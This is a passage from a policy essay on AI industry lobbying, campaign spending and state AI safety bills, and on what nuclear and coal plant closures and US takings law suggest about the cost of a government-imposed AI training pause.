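| Six-week training delay | $8 billion | $80 million |
| One-year training pause | $60 billion | $600 million |
| Three-year training pause | $170 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Permanent training pause | $700 billion | $7 billion |

These amounts are ceilings. A sensible company would stop sooner, once an extra dollar of lobbying no longer prevented a dollar of expected loss.

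Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. For the company in the example, a campaign of that size would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a three-year pause by one in 6,500.

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out a similar gap in 1972, and economists have argued about it ever since. The low chance of a pause can't fully explain the gap, because removing even a 1% chance would be worth $1.7 billion to the company.

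Money seems to have little effect on big, visible decisions. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) reviewed dozens of studies of campaign donations and legislators' votes. In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the intended effect. Legislators also have to please their voters and their party, and a company that spends too openly can turn voters against it.

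Companies may also limit their political spending because a successful campaign helps rivals who paid nothing. Some kinds of influence barely appear in lobbying records. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Barnett mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

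Lobbying can pay extremely well on technical questions that few voters follow. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated that companies that lobbied for a temporary US tax break on foreign profits saved about $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. If AI is similar, the industry's lobbying is more likely to change a definition or a penalty in an AI testing law than to defeat a popular ban.

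### Why a few companies organize more easily than the public

Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five companies $60 billion each and be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $340 billion and the companies would lose $300 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while a citizen who spent $100 on the cause would hardly affect the outcome and would get the $1,000 anyway if other people got the rule passed.

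The funding of Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry campaign network, fits this account well. The network had raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's page *Leading the Future*, which tracks federal election records. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million of that, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Together, these contributions made up 93% of the total.

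Not all of the money opposes regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." A small group of rich people can also organize for regulation, and in 2026 many of them worked at Anthropic.

### Federal lobbying

The table combines 2025 totals from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* with Issue One's figures for the second quarter of 2026.

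| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | | $1.2 million |

Much of this money has nothing to do with slowing AI, since companies like Meta also lobby on issues such as child safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) tried to separate out AI-related work and found that lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.

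The labs' spending is small but growing fast. Four years ago, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. POGO found that the three companies spent a combined $7.5 million or so in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO appears to count more than Issue One does, so its total isn't comparable with the table. Meta still spent the most of any big technology company that quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

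Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on lobbying for at least two consecutive quarters, although it generally asks for more regulation. So a lab's lobbying budget is a poor measure of how strongly it opposes regulation.

### The campaign groups

AI's backers put larger sums into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate.

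Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, mainly seeks a single federal AI framework that would override stricter state laws. It has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans and a third, created late in the campaign, for candidates who support data centers. By April 2026 the network said it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is far more than election records show, perhaps because one affiliate is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

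Public First is a rival network that supports tighter regulation. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million in gifts from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, and another $20 million in July. The company's money came with a ban on election spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. It may still help in elections indirectly if it pays for the nonprofit's other work and frees other donors' money for candidates.

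Meta set up its own groups for state races. Quartz quotes a Meta executive as saying that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatens investment in AI.

| Network | Money raised or pledged | Spending on races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million in election records | $37.6 million in 50 races |
| Public First | $80 million, by its parent nonprofit's own count in June | $23.3 million in 14 races |
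| Meta's four groups | $65 million | $1.9 million by about June 2026 |

The parent nonprofit's total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Meta's $65 million from The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reported that two of Meta's four committees were still dormant in the summer. News stories often quote how much the groups have raised, but unspent money can affect candidates only through the threat that a large fund poses.

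### What the money achieved in elections

The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that groups favoring regulation spent $19 million to support Bores and that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

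Bores, Leading the Future's chosen opponent, lost, but the group gained little in policy. Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and promised much the same regulation as Bores. The ads may not have decided the race, since Lasher was the favorite from the start and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him.

Attacks like this may be meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the campaign served as a warning to legislators about what could happen if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input. If the warning worked, its effect would be hard to detect because legislators would decide not to introduce bills.

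After New York, the industry became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's analysis and states that by October 26 Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI and data centers had become.

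The network's largest general election bet was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million on the midterms, most of it from cryptocurrency groups. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million to them, including most or all of the $64 million that failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates favored by the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, but many of them probably lost because 2026 was a good year for Democrats.

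AI groups did better in safe seats. Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed early primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Backing a likely winner may make that legislator more willing to listen when a committee is deciding the details of a bill, even though it doesn't change who gets elected.

### California's two AI safety bills

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the proposal for a new regulator and to rely less on penalizing developers before any harm had occurred.

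In August 2024 the legislature amended the bill to remove the proposed regulator and narrow the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the changes addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. This is the clearest case of a company influencing AI legislation, because Anthropic made its requests in writing, the amendments matched them, and the sponsor linked the changes to the company's concerns. Anthropic then gave the amended bill what Rogelberg calls tentative support.

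Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The link between industry pressure and the veto is weaker. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size without considering how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was plainly thinking about the industry. But several members of Congress and some academics had also urged him to reject the bill, and he might have vetoed it without any lobbying.

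Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require anyone to stop training. Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it that September. Wiener probably asked for less because of the earlier defeat, although an expert group that Newsom had convened also recommended transparency.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law puts almost none of the money invested in AI at risk, so its passage doesn't show that a legislature could impose a slowdown against the industry's wishes.

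### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored with Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed New York's legislature in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it went beyond transparency and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Technology trade groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. She signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text much closer to SB 53. A month earlier, Leading the Future had announced that Bores would be its first target.

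The timing is consistent with industry pressure having weakened the law, but Hochul had other reasons to change it. She presented the final version as part of a common standard with California, which is easier for companies to follow and harder to criticize as part of a patchwork of state laws. Trump had also just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Industry lobbying probably contributed to the amendments, though it is impossible to say how much.

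Campaign money is an even less certain cause. Bores kept working for the bill after becoming a target, and Hochul still signed it. The attack ads came months later, so they may have been meant more to punish support for the law than to change it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also supported RAISE.

### Federal override of state laws

AI companies and investors wanted Congress to replace state AI rules with a single national standard, or at least to block the state rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defense bill also failed.

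These were expensive defeats for the industry in a business-friendly Congress. They suggest that even a large financial stake gives an industry little influence once an issue becomes visible and both parties have reason to object. Opposition here was bipartisan because Republican governors also wanted to keep their states' powers.

Trump's order that December gave the industry part of what it wanted, but an executive order can't cancel a state law, so companies still needed the courts or Congress. The order matched their request, but lobbyists may have had little left to do because Sacks was already making the industry's case from inside the White House.

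### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has asked for stronger federal rules than most of its rivals have. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modeled on aviation safety. Independent testers would check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

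Anthropic then circulated a draft bill to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which describes Politico's report, the government could block a model only by showing a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

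That list omits automated AI research, although Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making it central to the business plan. The draft would cover such research only if it led to one of the other dangers. It would also let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

The draft bill's terms would pose little risk to investors. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court could block a model for 45 days. In the share-price model, freezing all of a $1 trillion company's growth for that long would cost about $8 billion, and blocking only one AI model would probably cost less.

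The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

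Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill didn't include everything the company wanted and that the company's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Legislators learn from an opening draft what a company will settle for, so a weak one can lower everyone's expectations.

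Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill has not changed federal law. Its only known effect so far has been on Anthropic. Unpaid criticism from safety advocates led the company, within days, to say that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and to promise to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic weakened the draft because of its debts to computing suppliers or its coming share sale. The company may instead have wanted a bill that a Republican Congress would pass. But the gap between Amodei's essay and the draft shows why a lab's public support for binding rules needs checking against the text its lobbyists hand out.

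### Do the companies with the most to lose oppose regulation?

The size of a company's financial commitments does not alone determine its politics. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, but Anthropic supported the RAISE Act, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against the bill's sponsor. Andreessen Horowitz gave the network behind that campaign twice as much as the Brockmans did, although it has no comparable computing commitments. In 2024, Elon Musk supported SB 1047 while his AI company, xAI, was building one of the world's largest data centers.

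Beliefs may explain some of these differences. Barnett points out that AI companies tend to choose leaders who are convinced of advanced AI's benefits. Such people might oppose restraint even if they owned no shares, while those who joined Anthropic out of fear of AI might support restraint despite owning many shares.

Critics explain Anthropic's position as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." If a testing law cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.1% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

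That argument is stronger against rules that apply to every developer. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's draft also includes a $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta can easily afford the same tests as Anthropic, so the cost alone would do little to hold them back.

Rules could instead help Anthropic by making its reputation more valuable. Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that heavier regulation suits a company that sells itself as the ethical, compliant choice. They call both labs' positions more marketing than principle. This is plausible but hard to test, because a sincere company would also build its reputation around safety and support laws that required it. Anthropic's support would be more convincing if the company backed a rule that hurt its own sales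 more than its rivals'.

Commitments of this size therefore don't reliably predict whether a company will support regulation, though they may better predict which rules it supports. The laws and drafts that labs have endorsed so far mostly require publication, testing and short delays, all of which leave their revenue nearly intact.

### Nvidia and the limits on chip sales to China

US limits on chip exports have cost Nvidia far more than any state AI law has. The government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted one of those chips, the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it couldn't sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also lost about $2.5 billion in H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month, and expected to lose about $8 billion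 in the next.

The government was willing to strand Nvidia's inventory and cut the company off from a huge market without compensation. It had a national security reason that many members of both parties accepted, and Nvidia could survive the loss because customers elsewhere were buying all the chips it could make.

The administration began to retreat three months later, in July, when it said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%, but still barred sales of Nvidia's newest chips.

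Nvidia's spending on lobbying had risen sevenfold, to $4.9 million for the year, and Jensen Huang had argued the company's case to Trump in person. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents the reversal as one of the industry's rewards. But the US government was also negotiating with China over rare earth minerals, and Sacks argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang's access to the president probably mattered more than the $4.9 million. The government also had a financial reason to relent, since it stood to receive a share of the revenue.

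Limits on chip exports also divided the AI industry. Anthropic supports these limits, which hurt Nvidia, one of its suppliers, but also hamper Chinese rivals and may leave more chips for American buyers. If customers like Anthropic accepted a training pause, Nvidia could not count on them to defend its sales.

The administration could easily relax the export limits because it did not need a vote in Congress. A training pause based on an executive order would be similarly vulnerable to lobbying by one well-connected chief executive. If Congress wrote the pause into law, opponents would need votes in both chambers to repeal it, although an administration sympathetic to them could still enforce it weakly.

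## How governments closed nuclear and coal plants that still had value

Nvidia got no compensation for the chips that export limits stopped it from selling. Energy policy offers larger examples with a longer record. Since the 1990s, governments have ordered nuclear and coal plants to close early and have opened protected electricity markets to competitors. The owners have lobbied, sued and bargained over their losses.

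### How threatened assets shape politics

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between two groups of owners. One group owns assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and the other owns assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Each new policy changes what these assets are worth and, because wealth brings political influence, who has the power to shape the next policy.

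When a government closes coal plants, their owners have less money for lobbying and officials have less reason to worry about harming them, which makes the next restriction easier. Letting the owners build more plants makes it harder. Politics becomes "existential" when a policy could wipe out an asset its owner depends on. Selling the asset doesn't end the opposition, because the buyer then has the same reason to fight the policy.

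If the theory also holds for AI, opposition to a slowdown should grow as companies build more data centers. Opposition to a full shutdown should be much stronger than opposition to a training pause, which would let companies keep earning money from existing models. Owners of assets that advanced AI could make worthless, such as some software companies, might support a slowdown.

Colgan and colleagues give mostly illustrative evidence. For example, the five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, which shows that owners resist, but not that their resistance decided the policy. They also accept that culture and institutions matter, since oil-rich Norway is fairly supportive of climate policy.

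In a more systematic test, Jessica Jewell and colleagues (2019) studied countries that had joined an alliance to phase out coal power. They found that members were mostly wealthy, used little coal and had pledged to close mainly old plants. That fits the idea that governments are reluctant to close plants that still have value, though rich countries also have more capable governments and can more easily afford replacements.

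Gregory Unruh introduced the related idea of carbon lock-in in 2000. Fossil fuel technology and the institutions around it, such as regulators, suppliers and training programs, help keep each other in place. Costs also contribute. If a new coal plant needs $80 per megawatt-hour to cover all its costs and a new wind farm needs $60, an investor starting from nothing would build the wind farm. But if the coal plant already exists and costs only $40 per megawatt-hour to run, its owner will keep selling at any price above that. Past spending can therefore keep an old technology in use even if the owner ignores sunk costs.

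Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that limiting warming to 2°C could strand $4 trillion of fossil fuel assets. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022) traced potential losses on oil and gas fields to the fields' final owners and found that most would fall on private investors in rich countries, partly through pension funds.

AI data centers also cost little to run compared with what they cost to build. But a coal plant does damage whenever it runs, whereas the main worry about frontier AI is the next model, and finished data centers don't commit anyone to training it.

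### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany decided to give up nuclear power before the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. A 2002 law, based on a deal with the utilities, capped the electricity each reactor could still generate but set no closing dates. In December 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, as the utilities had wanted.

The same government canceled the extension months later, after Fukushima. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors at once and ordered the last to close by the end of 2022, and the utilities sued.

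Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) that the closures were not an expropriation, because no one had acquired the plants. The government also didn't have to pay for canceling the 12 extra years of operation, because those years had been granted by a political decision and the owners hadn't earned them. It did owe some compensation to two companies that could no longer use up the electricity allowances they had received in 2002, and to owners who had invested in their plants during the three months when the government was encouraging them to expect longer lives.

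The court also held that parliament could respond to a change in public attitudes toward a high-risk technology, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger. A similar principle would help a government that slowed AI after an accident abroad.

Germany's parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) found that the law had never taken effect. It also found the law inadequate because it required companies to try to sell their unused allowances before they knew what terms they would have to accept.

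The German government and the utilities settled in March 2021 for just over €2.4 billion. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* gives the shares as €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. The rate for lost electricity was €33.22 per megawatt-hour. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case in which Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall had sought around €4.7 billion.

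Sunk capital made Germany's nuclear exit more expensive, by about €29 per resident, but didn't prevent it. The plant owners' influence probably helped them win the 2010 extension, which could have delayed the exit by years if the Fukushima accident hadn't happened. The last reactors closed on April 15, 2023, three and a half months late, but DW's *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations* attributes the delay to fears of an energy shortage after Russian gas supplies stopped.

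### Coal closures with and without payment

Germany decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. It held auctions in which owners of hard coal plants named the payment they would accept to close. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* reports that the first auction cost €317 million, an average of €66,259 per megawatt.

One winner was Moorburg, a Hamburg plant that had opened only five years earlier and cost about €3 billion to build. At the average price, its 1,600 megawatts would have earned Vattenfall about €106 million. An owner who accepts less than 4% of the construction cost clearly expects little future income from the plant. Ember's *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020) calculated that 93% of the hard coal fleet had been losing money since the end of 2018. It argued that the market was already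 pushing coal out and that the auctions' capacity limits might slow its exit.

These auctions work best when many owners compete. In Germany's third coal phase-out auction, the government sought to close more capacity than owners offered, so every bid won. The average price rose to about €102,800 per megawatt, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

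Lignite, a dirtier type of coal, had only two main owners, so the German government negotiated with them instead. RWE is legally entitled to €2.6 billion in compensation and LEAG to €1.75 billion (European Commission, 2024). In 2022 RWE agreed to stop generating power from coal in 2030, eight years earlier than planned, without extra compensation. LEAG's plants in eastern Germany will close between 2028 and 2038 (Clean Energy Wire, *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*).

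Existing capital raised the price of Germany's coal exit and probably delayed it, although eastern Germany's mining jobs were also a reason to wait. The latest threat to the 2030 date has more to do with electricity supply than with existing capital. In August 2026 RWE's chief executive said the company was keeping to the date, which its contract clearly sets out (trend's *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026)). The premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where RWE's lignite plants are, cast doubt on it in November, citing supply security and prices (Amelang's *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland* (2026)).

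The Netherlands relied mainly on advance notice. In December 2019 it banned coal power but gave the newest plants until 2030 and offered no general compensation. An older plant near Amsterdam, which had to stop almost immediately, received €52.5 million.

Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion on a coal plant in Rotterdam that would be only about 15 years old when the Dutch ban on coal power took effect in 2030. It sued for compensation and lost, first in 2022 and again on appeal. The appeal court, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), accepted that the ban might do very serious harm to Uniper's property. But the government had repeatedly warned, before Uniper finally decided to build in April 2009, that new coal plants would have to cut their emissions drastically. The court therefore considered building the plant an ordinary business risk for a large professional investor. It also gave some weight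 to the ten years' notice.

RWE and Uniper had also tried international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. RWE claimed €1.4 billion from the Netherlands in February 2021. In July 2023 Germany's highest civil court confirmed that EU law didn't allow such a case against another member state, and RWE moved to withdraw its claim, as SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands* reports. Uniper dropped its case too.

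The owners' investment didn't stop the Dutch coal ban or add much to its cost, though their plants did get a later closing date. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said that fear of lawsuits hadn't held back any of its policies. Governments rarely admit that lawsuits deter them, but this one did keep its ban throughout the litigation.

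### Stranded costs in US electricity markets

Until the 1990s, most US utilities were regulated monopolies. They had to serve everyone in their area, and regulators let them charge customers enough to recover sensible investments plus a limited profit. When states began letting customers buy power from competitors, expensive plants could no longer earn back what they had cost. For each utility:

*Stranded cost = value of its assets under regulated prices − their value under competition*

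A nuclear plant worth $3 billion under the old rules and $1 billion under competition would have a stranded cost of $2 billion. In 1995 the rating agency Moody's estimated the national total at about $135 billion.

Utilities argued that regulators had approved their investments and had to let them recover the money. The economists Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber defended this view, describing regulation as a contract that states couldn't simply abandon. But in 1989 the Supreme Court had let Pennsylvania stop utilities from charging customers for nuclear plants they had planned but never finished. States therefore had some freedom to refuse compensation, and their decision to grant it was partly a political bargain.

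In 1996, California won its utilities' support for competition by letting them recover their old investments. It froze electricity rates, and the utilities used the difference between those rates and their lower running costs to pay off the investments. Small customers received a 10% discount, which the state financed with bonds that the same customers had to repay.

New Hampshire tried to be less generous than California. Its largest utility had gone bankrupt in 1988 over the cost of a nuclear plant, and in 1997 the utility sued to stop the state's plan for competition. After years of litigation and a settlement, the utility's customers could choose another supplier in 2001. Sunk capital delayed competition in New Hampshire by about three years, while in California it mainly raised the price customers paid.

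AI companies can't easily claim the same bargain, because no regulator ordered Meta to build data centers or limited its profits in return for a guaranteed market. The electric utilities that build power plants for those data centers could claim it. If an AI slowdown left them with too much capacity, they might ask regulators to let them recover the cost from households.

### Could AI investors demand payment?

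The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough, even if the owner keeps the property. Courts usually decide this with a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs three factors:

- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it interferes with reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
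- what kind of government action it is, since physically occupying property is more likely to be a taking than a general rule that limits its use

In *Penn Central*, the owner of Grand Central Terminal challenged New York's refusal to allow an office tower above the station. The owner lost partly because it could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. A data center owner under a training pause would be in a similar position, because it could keep selling inference. In the earlier example, a training pause reduced the value of a one-gigawatt site by 29%, while the Supreme Court has upheld rules that reduced property values by 75% or more.

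A temporary ban is also hard to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A closer precedent is a 1942 order that closed gold mines to free their workers and equipment for the war effort. The mine owners sued for compensation, and the Court ruled against them in 1958.

A full shutdown would give owners a stronger case because it would destroy far more value. But the court has said that owners of movable property, which would normally include chips, should expect that new rules might make it worthless. And the buildings and power connections would usually keep some value.

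Companies would have the strongest claims if the government took physical possession of their property. In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a program requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. Barnett's proposal to gather AI chips into monitored data centers could therefore be expensive if the government seized the chips, and much cheaper if companies kept ownership and moved them under a general safety rule.

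| Policy | Likely strength of a takings claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government seizes chips or data centers | Strongest | Physical taking normally requires payment |
| Full shutdown | Moderate | Severe loss, but a safety purpose and some remaining value |
| Construction moratorium | Weak for new projects, stronger for half-built sites with permits | Often temporary; builders may have relied on the permits |
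| Training pause | Weak | Owners can still sell inference |
| Testing and licensing rules | Very weak | Mostly delay |
| Voluntary agreed pacing | None | Companies restrict themselves |

Lenders and landlords would have weaker claims than the owners of the equipment. In a 1923 case, a customer with a valuable contract for a company's steel got nothing after the government bought up the company's output during wartime. By the same reasoning, a landlord whose tenant stopped paying because of an AI law would probably have to sue the tenant rather than the government.

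The government would be more likely to owe compensation if it had made an explicit promise. In *Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress banned a favorable accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings banks. If federal agencies signed contracts guaranteeing that a company could train AI on a particular site, a later pause could be expensive for the government.

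Foreign investors may also be able to use investment treaties, many of which let them take a government to an arbitration panel. The panel can usually award money but can't cancel the law. Few of the biggest foreign backers of US data centers have this option, because the United States has no such treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates. It does have one with Singapore, whose sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. American companies could also bring claims against other countries that restrict their data centers.

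Those claims would still be hard to win. When California banned a gasoline additive, the Canadian company Methanex sought about $970 million under a trade agreement. In 2005 an arbitration panel rejected the claim, reasoning that a fair, nondiscriminatory rule with a public purpose is not normally expropriation unless the government has made specific promises to the investor.

### What the cases suggest for AI

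Advance notice could reduce the cost of a slowdown, and governments can give it before deciding to act. The Dutch government benefited from warnings it had issued more than ten years before its ban. To keep its options open, the US government could announce now that companies investing in new training capacity may face limits. So far, Washington has mostly encouraged them to build. Anthropic has warned its shareholders about the dangers of AI, but a court would probably give more weight to warnings from the government.

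Long notice is riskier for AI than for coal, because labs could use the time to train the models the government hoped to prevent. A government would reduce that risk by announcing possible limits early but giving only short notice of a specific pause.

Exempting existing assets also lowers the cost of a restriction, but some exemptions let the restricted activity continue. In the 1970s Congress spared existing US coal plants from the strictest pollution standards for new ones, and owners kept many of them running for decades. Similarly, a construction moratorium that exempts existing data centers would let labs keep training there. A training pause that exempts existing models would protect much of the industry's income without allowing training to continue.

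The Dutch coal ban let owners keep running their plants on other fuels, but Uniper said that converting its plant wouldn't be profitable. AI companies already have a profitable alternative in inference, or running trained models, so permission to continue safer uses is worth much more to them than it was to Uniper.

Compensation could cover some of the remaining loss. In the earlier example, a training pause cut the one-gigawatt site's income by $3.5 billion a year. Covering that shortfall for 20 gigawatts of capacity would cost the government $70 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US GDP, and $210 billion over a three-year pause. That capacity would have cost $1 trillion to build at the example's prices.

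Compensating shareholders for lost growth would cost far more. By the estimate used earlier, a three-year pause would reduce US households' share wealth alone by $3.4 trillion, 16 times the payment to data center owners. The German court distinguished between allowances that owners had earned and an extension that politicians had given them, and that distinction is one reason to pay only for the lost use of equipment.

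The $70 billion figure is very rough, and owners would have an incentive to exaggerate how much training they had planned. An auction could help, because companies with inference customers waiting would accept less. But prices rise when too few owners compete, as the third German auction showed, and a handful of companies own most of the relevant capacity.

The government could also rent chips that labs no longer used for training. Renting all 20 gigawatts at the example's full price would cost $280 billion a year, so renting only part of that capacity would be more realistic. The government would at least get something useful for the money, such as computing for safety research.

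Paying owners may also strengthen opponents of the policy. In a later book, described in the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, Jessica Green argues that carbon pricing and offsets cater to fossil fuel owners. She would instead use tax and trade rules to constrain those owners and create new owners of green assets. For AI, this could mean requiring outside testing, which would create an industry that profits from safety rules.

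### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments acted in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how often sunk capital prevents action altogether. Colgan and colleagues describe Bełchatów, a Polish town whose power plants supply about a fifth of the country's electricity and whose coal company employs 8,000 people. Poland agreed with its unions in 2021 to keep mining hard coal until 2049. Governments may never set an early closing date for an industry that matters that much to voters.

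Slowing AI should be easier in some respects than closing nuclear and coal plants was. Chips last for years and coal plants for decades, so owners would need less compensation for each machine, provided they stopped buying new ones. A few large companies control most frontier AI, so a government might be able to settle with them all at once, as Germany did with four nuclear utilities. It wouldn't have to negotiate with all of their lenders and shareholders, who are much more numerous.

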